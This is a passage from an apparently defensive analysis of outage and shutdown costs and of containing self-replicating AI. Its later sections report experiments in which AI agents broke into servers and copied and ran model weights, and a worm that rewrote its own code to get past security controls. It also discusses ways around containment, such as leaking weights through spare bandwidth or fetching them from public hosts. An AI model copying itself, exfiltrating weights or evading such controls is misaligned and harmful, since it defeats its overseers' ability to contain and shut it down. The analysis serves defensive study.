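Visits rose by only about 5% when governments lifted the orders. In a later check, Goolsbee and Syverson found that ending orders in summer 2020 raised visits by 7.7% and that new orders and advisories the following winter lowered them by 8.9%.

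Visits are an imperfect measure of income, because people may shop less often but buy more each time. The border comparison also misses any effect that an order had on both sides, for example by alarming people who heard about it on the news. Other methods have produced larger estimates of the effect of orders. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policy, though the study could not rule out that employment had begun to fall before the policies started. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, compared 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. Some of their regressions suggest that deaths were an important cause of lost growth, while others suggest that the strictness of lockdown mattered more. They also found that growth partly caught up in the quarter after a strict lockdown.

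### What closures cost in 1918

Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, asked whether American cities with fast, long closures in 1918 suffered more economically than other cities. They turned a trade journal's reports on business conditions ("good", "poor") into an index for 27 cities, where 100 means no disruption. Between September 1918 and February 1919, the index fell by 41 points in cities with fast, long closures and by 52 in the others.

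After adjusting for differences between the cities, they estimate that strict measures lowered the index by 5 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 14.7 points lower to 4.6 points higher. The closures could therefore have done some harm, but probably no more than a third of the harm the pandemic did. Part of the explanation is that the pandemic itself disrupted business. Newspapers of the time reported that cinemas in St. Paul lost nearly half their customers while they were still open, and that influenza kept more than a quarter of the Philadelphia telephone company's operators off work.

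The more surprising claim was that strict cities did better afterwards. Their manufacturing employment in 1919, relative to 1914, was about 10% higher than in other cities (95% confidence interval −1% to 20%). Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, objected to an early version of this result because many of the strict cities were in the fast-growing West. After they adjusted for earlier growth, the effect became a "noisy zero", too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

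Correia, Luck and Verner (2020), in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, pointed out that the critics' population figures for 1917 were estimates the Census Bureau made by extending each city's growth between 1900 and 1910. This method put Spokane's population more than 50% above its level in either the 1910 or the 1920 census. The reply is convincing about those figures but does not remove the problem, because there are no manufacturing data between 1914 and 1919. The researchers themselves called their evidence "indicative, not conclusive". It is good evidence that short, partial closures did not ruin cities, but not that the closures helped them grow.

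It also provides little evidence about stricter measures or milder diseases. Most businesses stayed open during the 1918 influenza. The disease killed many people of working age, so preventing infections protected the workforce more than it would have in 2020.

### Closing a Chinese city

China's later lockdowns show the cost of a strict order when few people are ill. In *The Economic Cost of Locking down like China*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked 1.8 million long-haul trucks, about a fifth of the country's total, from April 2020 to January 2022. During that period, 16 cities locked down fully, for an average of 24 days, and 18 locked down partially.

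Officials often closed a city within days of its first case. Even the three worst outbreaks averaged only 111 cases at the time of the lockdown, so fear of infection explains much less than it did in the United States. Closing a city fully for a month cut truck traffic to and from it by 59%, or 54% after adjusting for the number of cases. A partial closure cut traffic by about 20%.

In the researchers' model of trade between cities, income falls in proportion to truck traffic. That is a strong assumption, because programmers and accountants can work from home while the roads are closed. The model also leaves out sales that businesses make up later. But it can estimate the effect of closures that never happened:

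- Closing Beijing for a month would lower China's income that month by 2.5%.
- Closing the four largest cities would lower it by 8.7%. About 8.5% of that loss would fall on other cities.
- Closing all 315 cities in the data would lower their combined output by 52%.

The last figure amounts to a 17.3% loss when spread over a quarter. Chen and colleagues compare this with losses of 5.7% from Italy's lockdown and 5.1% from Canada's, which they estimate using Sweden as an example of a country without a lockdown. The loss from the Chinese order is much larger, partly because the order was stricter and partly because there was less voluntary caution to subtract.

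An early order prevents the most infections, but it also interrupts a society that would otherwise be working normally. A late order appears to cost less because the threat has already kept people away from shops. Xu and colleagues estimate that strict measures aimed at eliminating COVID-19 cost 40% to 90% of a month's output, and the loss continues for as long as the measures do. The best argument for accepting that loss is that an early closure may be short.

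### Learning lost to school closures

Closing schools can set back children's learning, a loss that does not appear in a year's GDP. The Netherlands closed its schools for eight weeks in spring 2020, between the two national tests that primary pupils take each year. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) compared the progress of about 350,000 pupils between those tests with progress over the same months in the three previous years. Pupils lost the equivalent of a fifth of a school year, about as long as the schools were closed, so on average they had learned almost nothing at home, even though the country has good internet access. Losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education.

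Some of this could be the effect of living through a pandemic rather than of the closure. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and a study of reading tests there found no loss among younger pupils, which suggests that closing the schools was the main cause. But many pupils can be absent even when schools stay open. A survey of Cincinnati's schools in December 1918, cited by Correia and colleagues, found that 12% of pupils were ill and parents were keeping another 20% at home as a precaution.

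### Outages and a deliberate shutdown

Accidental outages show the effects of a sudden loss of service separately from those of an attack or epidemic. On 8 July 2022, a configuration error at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Card payments failed across the country and some people could not reach emergency services. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, estimated the loss to the economy at C$142 million. Rogers also gave its customers about C$150 million in credits, but these were a transfer rather than an additional loss to the economy.

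On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated a direct loss of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines alone claimed about $500 million. When Amazon's cloud service failed for around 15 hours on 20 October 2025, Parametrix put the loss to American companies at $500–650 million. The time needed to restart can matter more than the length of the fault. Amazon's outage lasted far longer than CrowdStrike's faulty update was available, but most customers' systems worked again once the service returned.

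Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, shut down its own IT systems after criminals attacked it on 31 August 2025. CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover* describes this as a "proactive shutdown". Factories in several countries stopped. On 23 September, the company extended the pause to 1 October, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). UK production stopped for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

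The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion) and said it affected more than 5,000 organisations. Nearly all of the loss was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The total also includes the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*).

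The Centre published this figure while the factories were still restarting, and warned that it depended on the speed of recovery. The Independent reported that full recovery was not expected until January 2026. But output was back to normal by mid-November, according to iPress.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a *New York Times* investigation. If so, the true loss may be towards the lower end of the range or below it. The same article gives the company's own loss as about $350 million, but doesn't explain what that covers. The $350 million may leave out profit on cars that JLR never built.

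The larger uncertainty is how much of the £1.9 billion the shutdown caused. The attackers used ransomware, and iPress.ua reports that JLR switched systems off to stop it spreading. If the company had left them on, the factories might have stopped anyway, perhaps for longer. Because the estimate combines the effects of the attack and the response, we can't use it to judge whether disconnecting was a mistake. Maersk's losses from NotPetya have the opposite problem, because its network came down too late to limit the damage.

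### When a state cuts off the internet

In January 2011, Egypt's government shut down nearly all internet access for five days during mass protests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, about $18 million a day. The estimate mainly covered revenue lost by telecoms and internet companies. It excluded losses to tourism, online trade and call centres serving foreign customers, so the full cost was higher.

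NetBlocks and others estimate a wider loss, usually with some version of this formula:

cost = daily GDP × days × share of the economy that depends on the internet × share of the country cut off.

When Iran cut off most internet access during protests in January 2026, NetBlocks estimated the cost at more than $37 million a day, about 3% to 4% of Iran's daily output, depending on the exchange rate. Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for bypassing such blocks, used similar methods to estimate that deliberate shutdowns cost $19.7 billion worldwide in 2025. Russia accounted for $11.9 billion of that, although its shutdowns mostly affected mobile internet and many homes and offices kept their fixed connections.

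These figures do not separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the crisis around it. Shops close during protests whether or not the internet works, and the formula counts online sales that unrest would have prevented anyway. Separating the effects of lockdowns from those of fear poses the same problem, but nobody has done the equivalent of Goolsbee and Syverson's border comparison for a national internet shutdown.

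| Disconnection | Duration | Scope | Estimated cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stay-at-home orders, 2020 | Weeks | Businesses under an order | About 7% of customer visits | Comparison across borders |
| Full lockdown of a Chinese city, 2020–22 | One month | One city | 54% of the city's income that month | Truck traffic and a trade model |
| Dutch school closure, 2020 | 8 weeks | Primary pupils | A fifth of a school year's learning | Test results against earlier years |
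| Egypt's internet shutdown, 2011 | 5 days | Nearly the whole country | At least $90 million | Lost telecoms and internet revenue |
| Rogers outage, 2022 | About a day | Over 12 million customers | C$142 million | Share of GDP |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Hours to days | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Model of companies' exposure |
| Amazon cloud outage, 2025 | About 15 hours | Companies using the service | $500–650 million in the US | Model of companies' exposure |
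| Jaguar Land Rover shutdown, 2025 | 5 weeks | JLR and over 5,000 UK organisations | £1.9 billion, including the attack | Model of lost output and recovery |
| Iran's internet shutdown, January 2026 | Weeks | Nearly the whole country | Over $37 million a day | Share of GDP |

### Why a daily cost cannot be multiplied

Multiplying one of these daily figures by 30 days, or by the number of countries in the world, would give a nearly meaningless result.

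The daily figure is often too high for a short outage. Someone who can't buy shoes online on Monday may buy them on Tuesday, so the shop loses much less than a day's sales. The catch-up after lockdowns that König and Winkler describe is the same effect on a larger scale.

It is probably far too low for a long outage. A factory can use up its stock of parts for a few days and a small supplier can live on its savings for a few weeks, but losses jump when these run out. Four weeks into the JLR shutdown, the British government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to the company to support its suppliers. People also adapt, by using cash or finding another provider, which lowers the daily cost. Nobody can predict which effect will be stronger in a given month.

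A deeper flaw in the GDP formula is that if 4% of an economy depends on the internet, the estimated loss can never exceed 4%, however long the shutdown lasts. That limit may be reasonable for a day, but a month without payment processing for shops or delivery instructions for lorries would also stop businesses that statisticians don't count as part of the internet economy.

A global outage would also remove the outside help that limits the damage from local ones. During the Rogers outage, Canadians could borrow a phone connected to another network. In the Chinese trade model, a customer can partly replace goods from a closed city with goods from an open one. That model leaves out most of what might go wrong in a national closure, because Chen and colleagues had no data on which industries supply which others. Adding up national estimates assumes that each country fails while the rest of the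 world still works. No outage so far provides evidence about the effects of a simultaneous one, and whether anyone could cause one is a separate question.

### When is disconnecting worth it?

A defender who suspects an attack has to weigh the cost of cutting the connection against the loss it might prevent. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody disconnects, e the share of that loss that disconnecting would avert, and C the cost of the cut. On average, disconnecting pays when

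p × e × L > C.

Suppose disconnecting for a week would cost a company £30 million, an attack would cost it £300 million, and disconnecting would prevent 80% of that loss. The company would break even if the chance of a real attack were 30 / (0.8 × 300), or 12.5%. If it thinks the chance is higher than that, it should disconnect, even if it thinks the alarm is probably false.

C should include only the cost that disconnection adds. If the attack would have stopped the same systems for that week anyway, disconnecting adds the £30 million loss only when the alarm is false. With e measured as the saving after all downtime, the condition becomes p × e × L > (1 − p) × C, and the break-even chance falls to 11.1%. The difference is small here but grows as disconnection becomes more expensive.

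At a 12.5% chance of a real attack, the company disconnects seven times unnecessarily for every attack it stops. The eight cuts cost £240 million, the same amount the one useful cut saves. Whether an alarm reaches 12.5% depends on how common attacks are as well as how accurate the alarm is. Suppose it catches 90% of real attacks and also goes off in 5% of harmless incidents. If 10 in every 1,000 incidents are real attacks, it goes off about 58 times, and nine of those alarms, or 15%, are real. That is enough to justify disconnecting. If only five in 1,000 are real attacks, the share of real alarms drops to 8%, which is too low to justify it.

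Repeated false alarms also make the next cut less effective. Staff who have spent several weeks working on paper for no reason may wait for more evidence or quietly keep a connection open, which lowers e. Waiting raises p if the evidence gets stronger, but a fast worm may cause most of the loss in the meantime.

Making disconnection cheaper helps more than making the alarm slightly more accurate. If the company can isolate one part of its network for £3 million and still avert 80% of the loss, the break-even chance of an attack falls to 1.25%, so it would break even with 79 false alarms for each real attack. It could then disconnect that part at the first warning and cut off the rest only if the evidence got stronger.

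The rule treats a loss of £300 million as ten times as bad as one of £30 million. A company that would go bankrupt after the larger loss should disconnect at a lower probability than the rule gives. The answer also depends on whose losses count. A carmaker deciding whether to stop its factories considers its own costs first, but its suppliers lose orders if it disconnects and may lose more if the attack destroys its systems. The suppliers have no say in the decision and usually know the least about p.

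## Could isolating data centres contain self-replicating AI?

The largest AI models run on expensive hardware, most of it in data centres whose owners and locations are public. Isolating those sites would cost far less than disconnecting everyone and could probably limit how many copies of the largest models exist. It would do much less against smaller models. In 2026, researchers got models that fit on a single graphics chip to copy themselves through test networks, though these were far easier to attack than well-defended networks.

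### What a copy needs

A system's compute footprint is the memory, processors and bandwidth it needs to run and copy itself. For an AI model, the footprint depends mostly on the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers developers adjust during training. Each usually takes up 16 bits at first, but people often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. Four bits are half a byte, so a compressed model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB.

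| Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Copying time at 100 Mbit/s | Copying time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 81 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 11 hours | 7 minutes |

The slower speed is that of a decent home connection, and the faster one is common between servers. The Slammer worm was only 404 bytes, so even the 27-billion-parameter model is about 33 million times as large.

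The copy also needs hardware to run on. A model works through its parameters again for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, so they have to be held in very fast memory. A high-end data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) typically has 80 GB of such memory. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs at least seven GPUs, plus memory for the text it is working on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two such GPUs at $5–8 an hour. At that price, a server with eight costs about $175,000 to $280,000 a year.

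### The case for isolating data centres

A cordon around the data centre where a model runs could stop it from sending copies elsewhere, and other data centres could isolate themselves to keep copies out, which is called protective sequestration. A cordon is useful mainly for closed models, whose weights only the developer and its partners hold. It can't contain an open-weight model, because anyone can already download the weights. Defenders would instead have to keep copies of that model off suitable hardware.

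A cordon of this kind doesn't have to be an air gap, because customers need only the text that the model writes, which is tiny compared with the model. Suppose a server writes 5,000 tokens a second for all its users. At about four bytes per token, that is 1.7 GB a day. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to twice that amount, a trillion-parameter model would take about 290 days to leak out through the spare capacity. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic from the systems holding its model weights, largely for this reason.

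The same limit would let a 13.5 GB model out in about eight days, so it is a much weaker defence for small models. The limit also has to cover every route out, including the ones engineers use to move models between sites.

Keeping large models out of other data centres is harder. A copy needs only one suitable server, and universities, hospitals and ordinary companies also own some. A data centre with fast connections can receive even a trillion-parameter model in minutes, so a model's size does not keep it out. A transfer that large stands out on an office network but is routine at a site that hosts AI models.

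When AI agents reached the internet during tests in 2026, the models behind them kept running where they had started, as far as anyone has reported. Disconnecting those sites would have cut the agents off from their models.

### How well can models copy themselves?

Researchers first tested the steps of replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out, installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But it had ten tries at each task, and one success counted as a pass, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries would pass more than half the time. To replicate, a model would also have to complete all the steps in order.

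Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The table shows how far three generations of Anthropic's models got, excluding runs in which the model refused.

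| Model | Released | Runs | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The models did not improve at breaking in, because even the oldest one did that every time. They improved at moving a very large file and getting it to run on an unfamiliar machine. In other words, the compute footprint had been the main obstacle, and within nine months it had mostly stopped being one in this test. (If the four refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72% of runs.)

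These models copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that took up about 119 GB. They did not copy themselves because Anthropic keeps their weights private. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can spread a weaker one.

Some open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs using a single GPU. In a separate demonstration, it started on a rented server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

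The targets were very easy to break into. Each had one planted weakness and no other defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack and made sure the server had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

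That obstacle can be expressed as a reproduction number, R. For R to exceed 1, a copy that succeeds at a third of suitable servers has to find more than three of them, on average, before someone removes it. At an 81% success rate, which no model copying itself has reached, it would need to find just over 1.2. Better models can therefore spread with fewer targets, even if suitable servers stay equally scarce.

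### A worm that borrows processors

Most machines on an office network have no powerful GPU. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that could use them anyway. An infected machine without a GPU sends its queries to a model running on an infected machine that has one, so the first machine needs only the worm's ordinary program code, which is far smaller than the model.

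The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and household-style devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded, but when one copy failed to infect a machine, other copies tried again.

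Patching one flaw would not have stopped this worm, because it worked out a separate attack for each machine. It even used published descriptions to exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, gaining full control of the machine in 41 of 67 attempts. Blocking ports would have a similar problem unless it closed nearly every route.

As in the Palisade experiment, every machine had at least one planted weakness, and nobody was defending the network. The team also wrote tools to help the worm install itself. An attacker would have to build similar tools, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could download the model and release a worm the same day.

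The more important limitation for data-centre isolation is that the main runs did not test whether the worm could keep itself supplied with computing power as it spread. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have a GPU, but all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a new GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

If defenders disconnected every GPU machine the worm was using, the remaining copies would be left without access to a model. At the start of an outbreak, defenders might only need to block the connection to whichever outside GPU the first copy was using. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the worm has no single point of failure because disabling any group of infected machines leaves the others running. A worm like this is easier to contain than one that can run a model on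 every host, provided that defenders can find its GPUs.

The worm was also slow. It spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is equivalent to doubling roughly every day and a half, although the growth was closer to linear than exponential. At that speed an administrator might have time to respond, which would not have been possible with Slammer.

The worm had sometimes rewritten its own code after a failed attempt, including to get around local security controls, so the researchers enforced its isolation from outside the machines it controlled. Data-centre operators would need to do the same, since a limit on outgoing traffic is useless if the model can change it.

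### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread over cheap household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that in the study, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman split an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, which process data one after another, and together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second.

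At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes, and 100,000 tokens of attack planning takes three days. The whole model also stops if any one box goes offline. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. A replicator would therefore need spare boxes and a way to switch between them.

In a separate experiment on copying, GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, tried to spread a different model through a network of eight simulated Android devices, and reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 coordinated the spread but did not run on the devices itself, according to *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, a report from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The devices required no password, and Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

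Anthropic showed that a small model can run on weak devices and that a large model can install another model on them, but not that a small model can do both. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) that a 9-billion-parameter model set up another small model on eight of nine types of device but could not complete the whole sequence. The set-up success rate rose from 45% to 84% when each copy passed on notes about what had worked.

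According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic wrote that "the floor and the ceiling" do not yet cross, presumably meaning that the smallest model able to replicate is still larger than the largest model such devices can run. Anthropic expects small models to be capable enough to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. In its November report, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical.

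### The dispute over small models

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought that running a small model on cheap televisions was hardly a security crisis. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), he called the study an interesting technical paper but detected "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see open-weight models, which compete with its own, but the objections to its scenario are better judged one at a time.

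Some security experts had argued that models are too big to move efficiently. This is a good objection to a trillion-parameter model spreading through homes, where upload speeds are often low, but a much weaker one for a 13.5 GB model, which is roughly the size of two hours of high-quality streamed film. If 15 machines share a model that size, each needs to hold less than 1 GB. A copy may not even have to send the weights. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent noticed that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it to the new server from there, so the traffic came from a site that AI developers use every day.

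Conspicuous traffic also helps defenders only if someone is watching for it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each of their copies took 30 to 60 minutes to make. A replicator that doubled every hour would run out of vulnerable servers long before then.

The experts' other main objection was that a model could not find enough computing power outside data centres. The figures mostly support this. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one criminal group, infected more than two million machines, many of them Android TV boxes. iXBT reports that all of them together would match only about 40 specialised AI chips. Anthropic's test gives a similar result. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but together these would generate only about 52,000 tokens a second. Divided among 40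 chips, that is 1,300 tokens a second each, a plausible rate for a data-centre chip running a model of this size.

Forty chips' worth of computing is trivial for an AI company, but it could be enough for a self-replicating AI to keep a botnet running, find new devices and commit fraud. Anthropic also suggests that such an AI might break into data centres to get better hardware, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

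Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but is not persuaded that Anthropic has shown one. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that the break-in was trivial and that splitting a model across devices is not full propagation, because no device receives a complete working copy. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

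If the small programs depend on a few larger machines, defenders can look for those machines and cut them off, as they could with Guan's worm. But if each group of devices runs its own model, disconnecting one group doesn't affect the others. According to Global News, Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was worried that there might be no single place to shut such a system down.

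Bailey also argues that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behaviour and appearance the way some older worms do. Retraining seems unnecessary. Guan's worm rewrote its own code without it, and the Palisade copies differed in how they transferred and set up their files. Either kind of variation would make it harder to write one filter that recognises every copy.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the Palisade system as "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. This is a fair description, but earlier worms had no planner.

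The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and probability. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around summer 2027, not at the end of 2026. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, quoted by Geo News, said the chance of models spreading on their own is not zero but unknown. The experiments can't settle this because none measured how often a model would find a vulnerable machine on the real internet, or whether it would try to without instructions. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests by the end of 2025.

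### How much capable hardware is outside?

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The best open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

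Palisade's May 2026 results fit this pattern. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a top gaming GPU once compressed, scored 33%, while Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, scored 16%. The comparison is loose because the two had different supporting software and copied models of different sizes. If the same lag applied to Opus 4.6, a model running on a gaming GPU could match its performance between August 2026 and February 2027. However, Epoch AI warns that small models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks, in which case the practical lag is longer.

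These figures describe a delay, but the number of machines can also be roughly estimated. A compressed model with 27 billion parameters runs comfortably on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has more than 100 million monthly users. If one in a hundred has such a GPU, that is a million home computers. Guan and colleagues add that millions of GPUs of the classes they used have sold over four years, and that many are in company networks and research clusters. A reasonable guess is that one million to several million machines outside large data centres could each run a small but capable model.

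Only a fraction of these computers would be open to attack at any time. Most home computers sit behind a router that rejects unexpected connections, and many are switched off for much of the day. If 1% were vulnerable, a replicator would have 10,000 or more possible hosts, fewer than Slammer had. But unlike Slammer, it would not be limited to machines that share one flaw.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed to another source of hardware when it described rogue agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. An agent with stolen money can rent a server instead of breaking into one. Renting a single GPU able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1–2 an hour. Isolating the data centre from the internet would prevent this, but it would also cut off every honest customer, so checking who is renting is a more practical defence.

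### Which threats isolation would bound

| Threat | Where it could run | What isolating large data centres would do |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of a closed trillion-parameter model | Servers with at least 500 GB of GPU memory | Probably contain it, if the cordon is in place before the weights get out |
| Many copies of an open-weight model of that size | The same servers | Cap the number of copies, but miss suitable servers elsewhere |
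| A large model directing small programs on other machines | One large site, plus almost any device | Stop it once defenders find the site |
| Copies of a model with about 27 billion parameters | Gaming computers and single-GPU servers | Remove much of its best hardware, but leave perhaps millions of possible hosts |
| A small model split across household devices | TV boxes, cameras and similar devices | Keep it from moving to faster hardware, but not stop its spread |

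Isolating data centres would therefore limit a replicator's computing power more reliably than the number of machines it infects. That matters because a model writing one token every two and a half seconds is much less dangerous than thousands of copies of the best model available. Against a small replicator, however, the isolation would have to last as long as any infected devices remained, disrupting the data centres' customers throughout.

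Internet providers are better placed than data-centre owners to act on infected homes. Anthropic's study cites Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that caused large internet outages in 2016. When a provider quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who were not notified, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. In such a quarantine, the provider tells the customer about the infection and allows access only to a short list of safe websites. Two weeks would be far too slow against Slammer, but a model that needs three days to plan one attack might not infect many more homes in that time.

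## Could the internet be shut down to stop a spreading AI?

If a replicating AI reached too many machines to isolate one by one, a government might consider cutting off the network they share. Egypt and Iran have each disconnected themselves almost completely within hours, which was possible because a few companies carried nearly all their international traffic. No government could do the same to the whole internet at short notice, and even a successful cut would leave every existing copy of the AI in place.

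### Countries that have disconnected themselves

Networks use a system called the border gateway protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, or routes, other networks no longer have a path for sending it data. On the night of 27–28 January 2011, Egypt's main providers withdrew nearly all their routes within about half an hour, on government orders. One small provider, Noor, stayed connected for a few more days, and some Egyptians dialled foreign providers over ordinary phone lines, so the network-monitoring company Kentik slightly overstates the shutdown when it describes Egypt as completely unreachable.

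Iran has two international gateways, one belonging to a state telecoms company and the other mainly serving universities. The government controls all the major operators in one way or another, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), which also describes Iran's three earlier shutdowns. To study the two shutdowns in 2026, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, used daily scans from abroad to count the Iranian addresses that still seemed to respond.

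| Shutdown | Length | Main method | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawing routes | Near-total for most people |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Switching off mobile networks at night | Fixed lines stayed on |
| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtering at the gateway | International traffic down about 90% |
| January 2026 | 17 days | Discarding traffic at the gateway | Visible addresses down 98% |
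| March–May 2026 | 86 days | Discarding traffic at the gateway | Visible addresses down about 99% |

On 8 January 2026, Iran's government took more than two hours to bring the country's internet traffic almost to a standstill. That is quick for a government, but far too slow to stop a worm like Slammer.

It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a country has disconnected. Most Iranian routes stayed in place during both shutdowns in 2026, so anyone watching only the routes would have missed them. After each shutdown ended, the number of addresses that seemed to respond rose to 3.6 times its normal level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the excess to fake replies from equipment at the gateway.

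Some internet connections survived Iran's shutdowns. Volunteers with Starlink satellite terminals connected thousands of people in January, and during the second shutdown people shared Starlink connections with trusted contacts over Iran's domestic network, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026). They did this even though using Starlink is illegal in Iran and the government was reportedly jamming satellite signals with military equipment, according to Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026).

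An AI trying to cross the border would need only one such connection. If a shutdown stopped 99% of its attempts, the delay formula for leaky barriers gives 6.6 doublings. (The 99% fall in visible addresses doesn't show that a shutdown would stop 99% of attempts, because an AI could search for the connections that remained.)

The second Iranian shutdown cut international connections but left the domestic network working, so a replicator already in the country could have continued to spread there. In January, the authorities at first cut domestic services too, including some landlines.

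### Why the whole internet is harder to cut

Many countries could not disconnect themselves as easily as Iran. In 2012 the monitoring company Renesys counted 32 countries with more than 40 companies connecting them to the outside world, and 61 with only one or two.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet by itself at short notice. He assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He considers three targets.

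One way to shut down the internet would be through routing. If the largest international providers all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these providers, and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems at other networks would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might find new routes through smaller networks.

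Shutting down the domain name system, the internet's address book, looks easier but could hurt people more than the AI. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown. More importantly, a program can store numerical addresses and contact machines without looking up any names.

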